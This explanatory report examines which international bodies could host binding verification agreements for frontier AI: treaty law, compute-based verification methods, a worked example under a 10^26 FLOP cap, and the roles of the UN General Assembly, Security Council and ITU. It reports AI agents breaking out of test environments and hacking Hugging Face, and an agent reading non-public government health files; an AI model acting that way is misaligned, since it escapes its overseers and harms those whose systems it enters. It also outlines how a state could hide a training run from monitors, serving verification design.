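# Which international bodies can host binding verification agreements for frontier AI

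## What a host of a binding AI agreement has to do

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some researchers believe that such systems could do catastrophic harm across borders, and several groups have drafted international agreements to limit or supervise their development. Such an agreement is binding if international law obliges member states to keep their commitments. It also needs verification, which means that someone has to gather and check evidence that each party is complying. As of late 2026, states have concluded no binding agreement on verifying frontier AI.

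Hosting a binding AI agreement involves four tasks, which different bodies can share. They are negotiating and adopting a text, running the verification, judging whether the evidence shows a breach, and responding if it does. For example, a diplomatic conference could write the treaty and then disband, a technical agency could carry out inspections, and a political council could decide what to do about the results. A body that seems unsuited to inspection may therefore still be a good place to negotiate.

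Most research so far concerns verification. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide an agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them and the technical means of checking, but analyse only the technical means. They leave open who would operate the controls, what would trigger a response and how signatories would settle disputes. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) take no position on whether an international institution is desirable. They think one would be most useful where three or more states have to follow a complicated joint procedure, whereas two states could in principle check each other.

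### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Negotiators first adopt the text, which fixes its wording but does not oblige any state to carry it out. States then sign. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet amount to consent, but according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* it does oblige the signatory to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. States consent by ratifying, usually after a parliament or another domestic authority has approved. The treaty must still enter into force, which typically happens once a fixed number of states have ratified it, and it binds only the states that have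 consented.

A treaty can take a long time to enter into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties was adopted on 22 May 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980, more than ten years later. The compute (processing power, counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP) needed to train frontier AI has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. If that pace held, it would double about 21 times over a similar period.

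States can agree on a declaration more quickly because it commits them to less. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) explains that drafters of human rights instruments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that the parties are stating aspirations, not taking on obligations. A declaration's provisions can later become binding as customary law, as provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 have, but an AI agreement should not rely on this happening. A technical standard is a published specification for how to build or measure something. It does not bind states by itself, but a law, contract or treaty can make it compulsory. An AI treaty could therefore contain the duty ("no training run above the cap") and leave the method of counting to a standard that engineers can update without a new round of ratifications.

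Treaties bind states, but companies do most of the frontier development, so a state that ratifies has to impose the rule on its own companies through domestic law. Another state or an international body can then examine the activity itself, which Harack and colleagues call direct verification, or examine the national regulator that checks the activity, which they call indirect verification. Verifiers will tend to prefer direct verification because the information is more reliable, while the states under examination will tend to prefer indirect verification because it keeps foreigners away from their secrets.

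### What there is to verify, and why compute comes first

A binding agreement may not be worth much without verification, because each state might accept limits only if it knew that its rival was observing them too. Harack and colleagues point to the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of deals that negotiators could consider and helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

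The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief of June 2025, sets out what one party could check about another's AI. (The Board's scientists write independently, and their views are not the UN's position.) They begin with a limitation. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is not yet good enough for a developer to prove much about a model's inner workings to anyone else. What outsiders could verify now or soon lies mostly around the model:

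- how much compute a developer has, and how it divides that compute between training models and running them
- where the hardware is, roughly or precisely
- where the training data came from
- whether the developer followed the safety tests and mitigations that it declared

The Board gives five reasons for starting with compute. Frontier AI requires it. Compute is detectable, because large-scale training takes buildings full of machines. It is excludable, because a state can withhold chips but cannot withhold an algorithm that has already leaked. It is quantifiable, and its supply is concentrated, since one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find the same concentration further up the supply chain, where three firms produce high-bandwidth memory and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the chips.

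Compute is not a good measure of danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the size of a training run as a stand-in because nobody yet knows how to write a rule against "dangerous development" as such, and they expect the stand-in to get worse. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same number of operations, and developers can add capability after the main training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that if states control only compute, progress continues through data and algorithms, so a thorough agreement might also have to restrict some research, which is much harder to observe. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare also differ on the level at which to ban training outright, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

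### The methods and how ready they are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into showing that declared uses of large-scale compute obey the rules and showing that there are no undeclared uses. Almost every scheme starts with declarations, in which states report their AI data centres and the chips inside them, and developers report large training runs in advance. The UN Board describes a version in which cloud companies give a developer access to a large cluster only after confirming that the developer has notified its government or an international body.

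Inspectors can check whether the declarations are complete by tracking chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to hunting for secret data centres because fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips, whereas there are tens of thousands of data centres. Older chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable with more work, but they think that on the order of a million chips could stay unaccounted for.

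On-site inspection is low-tech by comparison. Inspectors visit a declared site, look for a random sample of the chips that should be there, match their identifiers against a registry and install cameras so that nobody moves or swaps hardware between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does similar work on nuclear material under its safeguards. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the two mechanism by mechanism.

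Counting chips does not show how they are being used, so designers have proposed hardware that would report this. Some of it would be built into the chip. For example, a chip could prove its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world, with the delay in its replies showing its distance from each server. This works only if nobody has extracted the secret key the chip uses to identify itself. Other devices would sit beside the chips, such as taps on the network cables between them or power meters. Harack and colleagues favour the separate devices because rival states could trust them more easily. No one can check the full structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it, so a state has little way of knowing whether a verification feature in a rival's chip contains a back door. A simple network device does not need a cutting-edge factory, so the two sides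 could build it together.

The most ambitious proposal is a jointly trusted data centre. While the inspected state's machines run, they produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that commit the state to specific data without revealing them. Later the state brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and both guard. Software that both sides have read confirms that the data match the earlier commitments, runs the agreed tests and releases only the result. The operators then delete the data. The inspecting state can also keep its test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. Harack and colleagues admit that the scheme cannot by itself cover computations that call on outside tools such as the internet, which AI agents now use for much of their work.

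Some of the technology needed for verification already exists. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic inspected each other's code and ran it on private data without exposing the data. They used technologies from the family that includes confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that protects data even during processing. Harack thinks these technologies are good enough for commercial models but would not rely on them to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

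| Method | How soon | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | Under a year, according to Scher and Thiergart | Millions of chips already in use, with no central record |
| Inspection, cameras, guarded perimeters | Now, or within about two years for joint monitoring | Labour, and access to sensitive sites |
| Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews | Ready, according to Baker and colleagues | Depends on how loyal the accomplices are |
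| Confidential computing on existing chips | Now, for secrets of moderate value | Attack by a major power |
| Devices beside the chip | Months of focused work for simple ones, according to Harack and colleagues; two to three years for tamper-proof ones across the existing stock, on Scher and Thiergart's estimates | No design has yet withstood serious attack |
| New features on the chip | Two to four years for location checks, and over a year more to replace existing chips | Trust in whoever made the chip |
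| Neutral data centre | Construction could begin at once | Security problems with no publicly known robust solution |

The forecasts behind these entries are uncertain. The UN Board asked experts whether hardware could verify compliance between states, and their answers ranged from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on what data centres compute are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart seem more optimistic about the short run, largely because of differences in how much intrusion is assumed. If a state lets foreign inspectors walk through its data centres and watch its machines, much of the missing technology becomes unnecessary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has the most drastic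 fallback. If its technical body finds that no method gives enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors verify that they stay off. This is feasible now but very expensive for the owner.

### One data centre under a cap of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose the parties prohibit training runs above 10^26 FLOP. An NVIDIA H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, one chip completes about 3.46 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a developer would need about 29,000 chips to reach the cap in that time. At this rate, the cap is equivalent to about 69 million chip-hours.

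To negotiate and adopt the text, the parties have to agree on more than the compute threshold. They also have to specify which chips count, whether later training of a finished model belongs to the same run, and what utilisation inspectors should assume when they convert chip-hours into operations. The assumed utilisation can determine whether a run exceeds the threshold.

Verification begins when an operator in a member state declares a data centre, say one with 30,000 chips, and the government passes the declaration on. Inspectors visit, match a sample of the chips against the registry and install cameras and network taps. From then on, the operator keeps a log of what the chips do. Under this method, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator has to prove only that too few chip-hours are unexplained for a forbidden run, not that every job was innocent.

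The site's operator has to account for 72 million chip-hours over 100 days. The log lists 50 million of them under answering users' requests and 22 million under training several small models. The inspectors re-run a sample of these jobs in a trusted data centre. Suppose the results match for only 10 million chip-hours, which leaves 62 million unexplained. At 40% utilisation, the chips could have performed 8.9 × 10^25 operations in those hours, which is under the cap. Above 45% utilisation, the total would exceed the cap. At this point the inspectors have found unexplained chip-hours but have not established a breach.

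Judging compliance means deciding whether a mismatch is a violation, which takes a different kind of authority from detecting the mismatch. The operator may have an honest explanation, since re-running a model does not always reproduce its output exactly. Baker and colleagues treat this as one of the engineering problems that verification has to solve. Whoever judges must decide how much mismatch to tolerate, whether the accused state bears the burden of proof, and whether to order another inspection. Harack and colleagues suggest human assessors as a last resort. The assessors would work inside the neutral data centre and report only yes or no. In the most sensitive cases they might have to live in isolation for years afterwards, because nobody can wipe a person's memory.

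If the judges find a breach, someone has to respond. The response could be a demand for corrections, a halt to new chip deliveries, an order to power the site down or sanctions on the state. In the draft superintelligence treaty, the technical body's own doubt is enough to require a shutdown, so the same body handles both verification and the first response. This makes the response fast, but it also gives inspectors a good deal of power over another country's economy. Baker and colleagues would rather have several parties approve any enforcement action carried out through the verification hardware.

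All of this assumes that the state declared the site. A hidden cluster of 29,000 chips would draw about 29 megawatts. The one open study on finding data centres in satellite images, which Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. A government that wanted to cheat could divide the work among six networked sites of about 5,000 chips, each too small to stand out, or run 10,000 chips for 290 days. It could also disguise the buildings. Satellite images are therefore not enough, and a host that wants to catch an undeclared run also needs the chip records, informants and member states' intelligence.

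### Six tests for a possible host

A candidate can be useful without passing all of these tests, since it may take on only one or two of the tasks. But for each test, the arrangement must include at least one body that passes it.

1. Power to bind. Can the body adopt a text that states then ratify as law, or does it only issue declarations and standards? If it cannot bind anyone, can it at least hand a finished draft to a body that can?

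2. Presence of the United States and China. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their whole report as an answer to how these two governments would check each other. An agreement without one of them may still bind its members, but it would leave the missing country's developers outside the cap.

3. Decision rule. Where every participant must agree, the accused state can block the finding against it. The same problem can reappear in hardware. Some designs let a chip run only while it holds a valid licence, and if all the parties must sign each licence, then any one of them can stop another's machines.

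4. Technical staff able to protect secrets. The inspectorate needs people who understand chips, networks and model training well enough to notice a false log. They will also see things that states and companies would pay a great deal to steal. A host that leaks once may not get a second visit.

5. Speed of revision. Algorithmic progress lowers the compute that a dangerous system requires, so a cap has to fall over time to go on covering the same systems. If each change needs fresh ratification by every party, the cap will lag. If a technical committee can change it alone, some states will not sign in the first place.

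6. Response to a breach. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the moment of detection and leave open what would deter a violator. A host needs an answer before the first case arrives, including for the case in which the violator is one of its most powerful members.

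## The United Nations General Assembly and Security Council

The United Nations (UN) has two political organs that could take on part of an AI agreement. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly can start treaty negotiations and adopt the finished text, but states can choose not to join the treaty. The Security Council has fifteen members. Its decisions can bind every UN member, including states that never agreed to them, but any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a decision.

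### How the General Assembly makes treaties

Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, the Assembly may discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to member states, which are free to ignore them. Most resolutions need a simple majority of the states present and voting. Under Article 18, "important questions", including recommendations on international peace and security, need two thirds. No state has a veto. The Assembly still tries to reach consensus, because a resolution that powerful states have voted against tends to have little effect. Consensus seems to be getting harder to reach. Arab News' *As new session opens at UN, outgoing and incoming leaders warn* reports that Annalena Baerbock, the president of the 2025–26 session, counted 317 resolutions but few processes that ended in consensus when she handed over to her successor.

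The Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty, which states then sign and ratify. It did this with the Genocide Convention in 1948 and the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996, after the conference that negotiated the test ban failed to reach consensus.

The UN's convention on cybercrime shows how long the process can take. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a committee, open to all member states, to draft the convention. The United States voted against but took part in the talks. The committee sought consensus and could fall back on a two-thirds vote. Five years later, in December 2024, the Assembly adopted the text without a vote. The convention still needed 40 ratifications to enter into force. The United States did not request a vote on the final text, but it did not sign the convention when it opened for signature in October 2025.

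The Assembly could start an AI treaty in the same way. In September 2026, a few days after 22 leaders called on UN members to explore a new institution for AI, Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that by late November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the Assembly to open negotiations. Nobody has settled whether an international body or national governments would enforce such a convention.

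### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Assembly has so far created two bodies for AI, and neither has any power over states or companies. Both grew out of a 2024 report by an advisory body of experts and legislators. The Assembly established them in an August 2025 resolution that all member states endorsed, according to Lennon in *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*.

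The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them for three years. (The Panel is separate from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which published the brief on verifying frontier AI.) The Panel publishes an annual report that synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. In the August 2025 resolution the Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can compare ways of verifying an agreement but is not supposed to tell states to adopt one.

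The United States requested a recorded vote on the appointments to the Artificial Intelligence Panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against (Paraguay and the United States), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The British delegate urged the members to agree on procedures for writing reports and handling differences of opinion, and to publish them. If states are already worried about who sits on a panel that summarises published research, they will probably worry much more about who inspects their data centres.

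In its preliminary report, released in July 2026, the Panel cautioned that the facts governments need to regulate AI could arrive too late to be used (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The report covers much more than frontier AI. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions its evidence on human rights violations, harms to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions.

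In September the Panel followed with a brief on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The brief described how agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Two months is fast for a UN body, but the Panel could write about the attack only because others had made it public. It has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a developer's logs.

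The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, scientists and civil society. They share best practices and information about serious AI incidents, and they discuss how to make national rules compatible. The Panel presents its report there. According to the United Nations, the Dialogue adopts no binding resolutions or regulations, so it has essentially no voting rule.

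The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that its co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, counted more than 4,000 participants, representatives of 170 countries and over 1,500 written submissions. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives lower figures of 3,000 participants and 163 countries. At the meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a fund for AI, a network for building countries' AI capacity and an initiative on environmental transparency, none of which would verify what a frontier developer is doing.

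The Dialogue is also restricted to civilian AI, although Guterres pointed out in Geneva that the same models and chips have moved onto the battlefield. If a compute cap covered only civilian data centres, a government could evade it by moving a forbidden training run to a military site.

The Assembly plans to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026 to build political support for the second Dialogue, which is due to meet in New York in May 2027. Informal plenaries do not adopt resolutions. The Global Digital Compact, the non-binding 2024 agreement that led to the Panel and the Dialogue, comes up for review in 2027. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure the creation of both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that states will be able to review and perhaps strengthen them only in 2027 or 2028. However, any state can put a resolution on AI to the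 Assembly at any time.

### The International Telecommunication Union and its standards

The UN's most practical work on AI takes place at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a specialised agency that writes technical standards, which it calls recommendations. In March 2025, the ITU adopted recommendation F.748.44 on benchmarking foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is now leading an effort to turn the recommendation into a shared testing system.

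In July 2026 the ITU launched a group on identifying AI agents, with backing from 54 governments. The group passes its specifications to Study Group 17, which writes the ITU's security standards and has increased its work items on AI agents from eight to 25 in a year. Some of this work could help inspectors, since it includes auditable records and ways to monitor or suspend an agent.

ITU officials favour standards largely because they think a treaty is unachievable. Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy secretary-general, said in Geneva that binding global frameworks are essentially impossible to achieve in the current political climate. He expects national rules and the policies of companies that sell worldwide to spread across borders instead. His colleague Bilel Jamoussi described standards as the most practical way to begin international cooperation on AI. Philippe Metzger of the International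 Electrotechnical Commission, another standards organisation, told Stokel-Walker that following standards also brings companies credibility and access to markets.

This is a fair argument for starting with standards, but they cannot replace a treaty. As Biometric Update points out, a standard can define what evidence an agent must leave behind, but not who has to comply, who inspects or what the penalty is. The ITU could specify how to count operations under a compute cap, but it could not make a data centre operator let anyone in to check the chips.

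Setting standards is also political. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs Study Group 17, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while the Chinese have planned and organised their participation. American officials may not trust a test of dangerous capabilities that a Chinese state institute helped to write. But the ITU includes poorer countries in the work. At Study Group 17's meeting in June 2026, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that borrow from the World Bank.

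### What the Security Council can order

Under Article 25 of the Charter, UN members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council can therefore bind all 193 member states without any of them ratifying a new treaty. Under Article 103, duties that arise from the Charter prevail over conflicting duties in other treaties.

The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Once it determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order measures such as trade sanctions or authorise military force.

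The Charter does not define "threat to the peace", and the Council has interpreted the phrase broadly. In 2014, it determined that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was such a threat. France has argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because AI gives more people access to expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Council probably has the legal authority to act on AI if its members want to.

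The Security Council's voting rule is a bigger obstacle. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. The Charter requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when the Council acts under Chapter VII. If inspectors accused the United States or China of a secret training run, that country could veto sanctions against itself.

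### Iraq, resolution 1540 and the snapback

The Council has used its powers to require inspections before. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council set the terms of the ceasefire in resolution 687 of April 1991. The resolution required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear material, and to let inspectors destroy or remove them. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. The first inspectors arrived about six weeks after the resolution. The Council's embargo on Iraqi exports was to last until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The Council never made that finding, and it lifted the sanctions only in May 2003, after a US-led invasion removed the Iraqi government.

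Trade records helped to expose Iraq's false declarations. UNSCOM learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported tonnes of the medium used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. Inspectors could similarly use a chip registry to check sellers' records for chips that buyers had hidden.

The Iraqi precedent is less encouraging in other ways. Although Iraq had just lost a war and faced more force if it refused to cooperate, it obstructed the inspectors for years. They left in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed the country. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, and the Council replaced the commission at the end of that year. An inspector in a frontier data centre would have access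 to secrets worth far more to a rival than most of Iraq's, so similar suspicions of spying could end an AI inspectorate early.

In April 2004 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540 under Chapter VII to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. It required all states to pass and enforce laws against such actors acquiring these weapons, and to control related materials through accounting, physical protection and export controls. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, had questioned whether fifteen states should legislate for the rest of the world, but voted in favour.

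An AI version of resolution 1540 could require every state to register its large computing clusters and to criminalise unreported training runs above a threshold. This would bind countries that had no interest in joining a treaty, including those that might otherwise attract developers with looser rules. But the Council created no inspectorate under resolution 1540. States report on their own laws, and a Council committee reviews the reports with help from a small group of experts. That might be enough for a country with a handful of data centres, but it would not reassure the United States and China about each other.

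The permanent members also gave up very little in 2004, because the resolution did not restrict their own weapons. An AI resolution would apply directly to companies in the United States and China.

The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 shows one way around the veto. The Council endorsed the agreement in resolution 2231 and lifted its earlier sanctions, but included a "snapback" procedure to restore them if Iran broke its commitments. Normally the Council must vote to impose sanctions, and any permanent member can veto them. Under the snapback, a party to the agreement could notify the Council that Iran was in serious breach, and the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A veto could block only that resolution, so Russia and China could not use theirs to protect Iran.

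France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favour and nine against, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Iran, Russia and China refused to accept that they had legally come back. The United States had tried to use the same procedure in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, and most of the Council held that it no longer had the right.

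AI negotiators could copy the idea. For example, the Council could permit exports of advanced chips to a state for as long as it complied. The permission would end 30 days after a notified breach unless the Council voted to renew it, so nobody could use a veto to protect a violator. But the permanent members would still have to agree to the arrangement at the start, and each could veto a version that applied to itself. Enforcement is also a problem because members that reject the result can refuse to apply the sanctions, as Russia and China did in 2025.

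### The Council's meeting of 23 September 2026

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under the British presidency, and the United States convened another in December 2024 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). South Korea organised an open debate in September 2025. France convened the meeting of 23 September 2026, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. According to the Center on International Cooperation, this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control.

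Four people from outside government briefed the members. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, told them that no country could contain the danger alone. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting and international agreements on AI that is safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing frontier AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face described the July attack and said that his company had used AI to defend itself.

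Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came closest to proposing a binding verification agreement. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with narrow commitments that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify one another's conduct. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he asked for an international way of reporting serious incidents.

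Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control superintelligence, the term President Trump had used for AI in his speech to the Assembly the day before. Kratsios saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. He told other governments to legislate for their own people, as the United States would for its own, according to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He did accept some cooperation, and is quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* as wanting the Council and similar bodies to share best practices that help countries build their own expertise.

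China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also attacked "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly, which dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* took as a reference to the United States. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that two months later, at another Council debate, Fu urged support for the UN as the main channel for governing technology. In the same speech he objected to technological barriers and to stretching the idea of national security too far. China could raise the same objection to verification through the chip supply chain, because it depends on controlling who receives the chips. China could also support the UN as a forum but refuse to let UN inspectors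 into its data centres.

Russia's deputy ambassador said that humans must keep control of AI but that each state should choose its own controls. He wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and to work by consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by 尚 and 谭 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Under a consensus rule, any participant could block a verification system. At the Council's December 2024 meeting, Russia had already warned against Western-led rules (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*).

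France and Britain were more favourable. Barrot said AI capabilities should not advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them, and urged states to write common rules within the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments had to ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent.

RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the meeting produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of development. Judging by these statements, the United States would veto any resolution that created a central AI verification system. Russia might well do the same.

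At the debate in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common methods of evaluating and verifying the risks of frontier AI, and for a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so this work will fall to his successor.

### The two organs against the six tests

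| Test | General Assembly | Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| Power to bind | Can adopt a treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it | Can bind all UN members directly |
| United States and China | Both are members, but the United States opposes the Assembly's AI bodies | Both have permanent seats |
| Decision rule | Simple or two-thirds majority, no veto | Nine of fifteen votes, and any permanent member can block |
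| Technical staff | A scientific panel without inspectors or access to secrets | None for AI, though it created an inspectorate for Iraq |
| Speed of revision | Slow if each change needs a new treaty; the treaty could delegate changes to a technical body | Fast when the permanent members agree |
| Response to a breach | Can only recommend measures | Sanctions or force, but a permanent member can veto action against itself |

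The General Assembly is good at adopting the text of an agreement but cannot enforce it. The Security Council can enforce an agreement against most countries, but not against the two where most frontier developers are based. Neither has the staff to run inspections, so either would need a technical agency for that.

The Council could act faster than its reputation suggests, since it could lower a compute cap with a single resolution and no ratifications. But if any permanent member vetoed the resolution, the existing cap would remain.

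### Arguments for and against the UN

Supporters point first to the UN's broad membership. A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries belonged to none of the significant recent international AI governance initiatives, while only seven, all developed, belonged to every one. Broad membership matters for verification as well as fairness, because a cap that applied in only a few countries would give developers a reason to build their data centres elsewhere. AI can also harm countries that have no AI laboratories. On the day of the Council's September meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics portal.

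The Assembly does not need unanimity, which weakens the critics' objection that 193 states are too many. The 117 states that voted for the Scientific Panel were enough to appoint it over American opposition. A majority could also open treaty talks, though it could not make the United States or China join. Baerbock herself said in Geneva that agreement among all 193 states was "almost impossible", but she has also argued that groups of countries can act before all of them agree.

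Critics also complain that the UN is slow and out of date. The Stimson Center notes that the Security Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945 and that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. The inspections in Iraq suggest that the UN can act quickly when the permanent members agree, so the delays may have more to do with their disagreements than with procedure. An inspectorate would also need a budget that did not depend on the goodwill of a country it was inspecting, and *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech* (Slodkowski, 2026) reports that Washington has slashed its funding for the UN.

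The veto is harder to overcome. The snapback removes it from one decision, but only if the permanent members agree in advance. The Assembly offers another way around it. Since 1950 it has claimed the right to recommend collective measures when a veto blocks the Council from acting, and it met on this basis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Assembly can condemn a violator and ask states to stop selling it chips, but states would be free to refuse.

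American opposition is the most serious problem, because it affects both organs. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, says a few companies and the governments that host them hold the power to slow or stop AI development. Oweke thinks any UN role beyond holding frank discussions depends on persuading the US government to invest in the institution, which he calls "an extremely uphill task".

The American position has shifted. The United States proposed the Assembly's first resolution on AI. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told officials to use US influence in the UN and other bodies to promote standards that favour innovation. The United States then joined the other member states in endorsing the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, but opposed both six months later. American officials seem to object mainly to outside control over US companies, and they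 might accept a smaller role for the UN.

The Iran agreement is a possible model for that role. Iran, the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union negotiated it outside the Council, which endorsed it within a week and required all UN members to respect the parts that concerned them. The United States and China could likewise settle the cap and inspections of an AI agreement between themselves, then use the Council to extend the duty to register large clusters to all other countries. Both would have an interest in this, since neither would want developers to move to a third country to avoid the cap. Countries that had no part in the negotiations would have reason to object, much as Pakistan did in 2004.

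## A new United Nations agency with inspectors

Neither the General Assembly nor the Security Council employs anyone who could inspect a data centre, so one solution is a new international agency with its own inspectors. Its supporters usually have the IAEA in mind. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the heads of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI projects, with authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. A few weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was open to the idea. A group of national leaders took up the idea in September 2026.

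### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched a joint statement at UN headquarters in New York. The text, which appears as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by qualified independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
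2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

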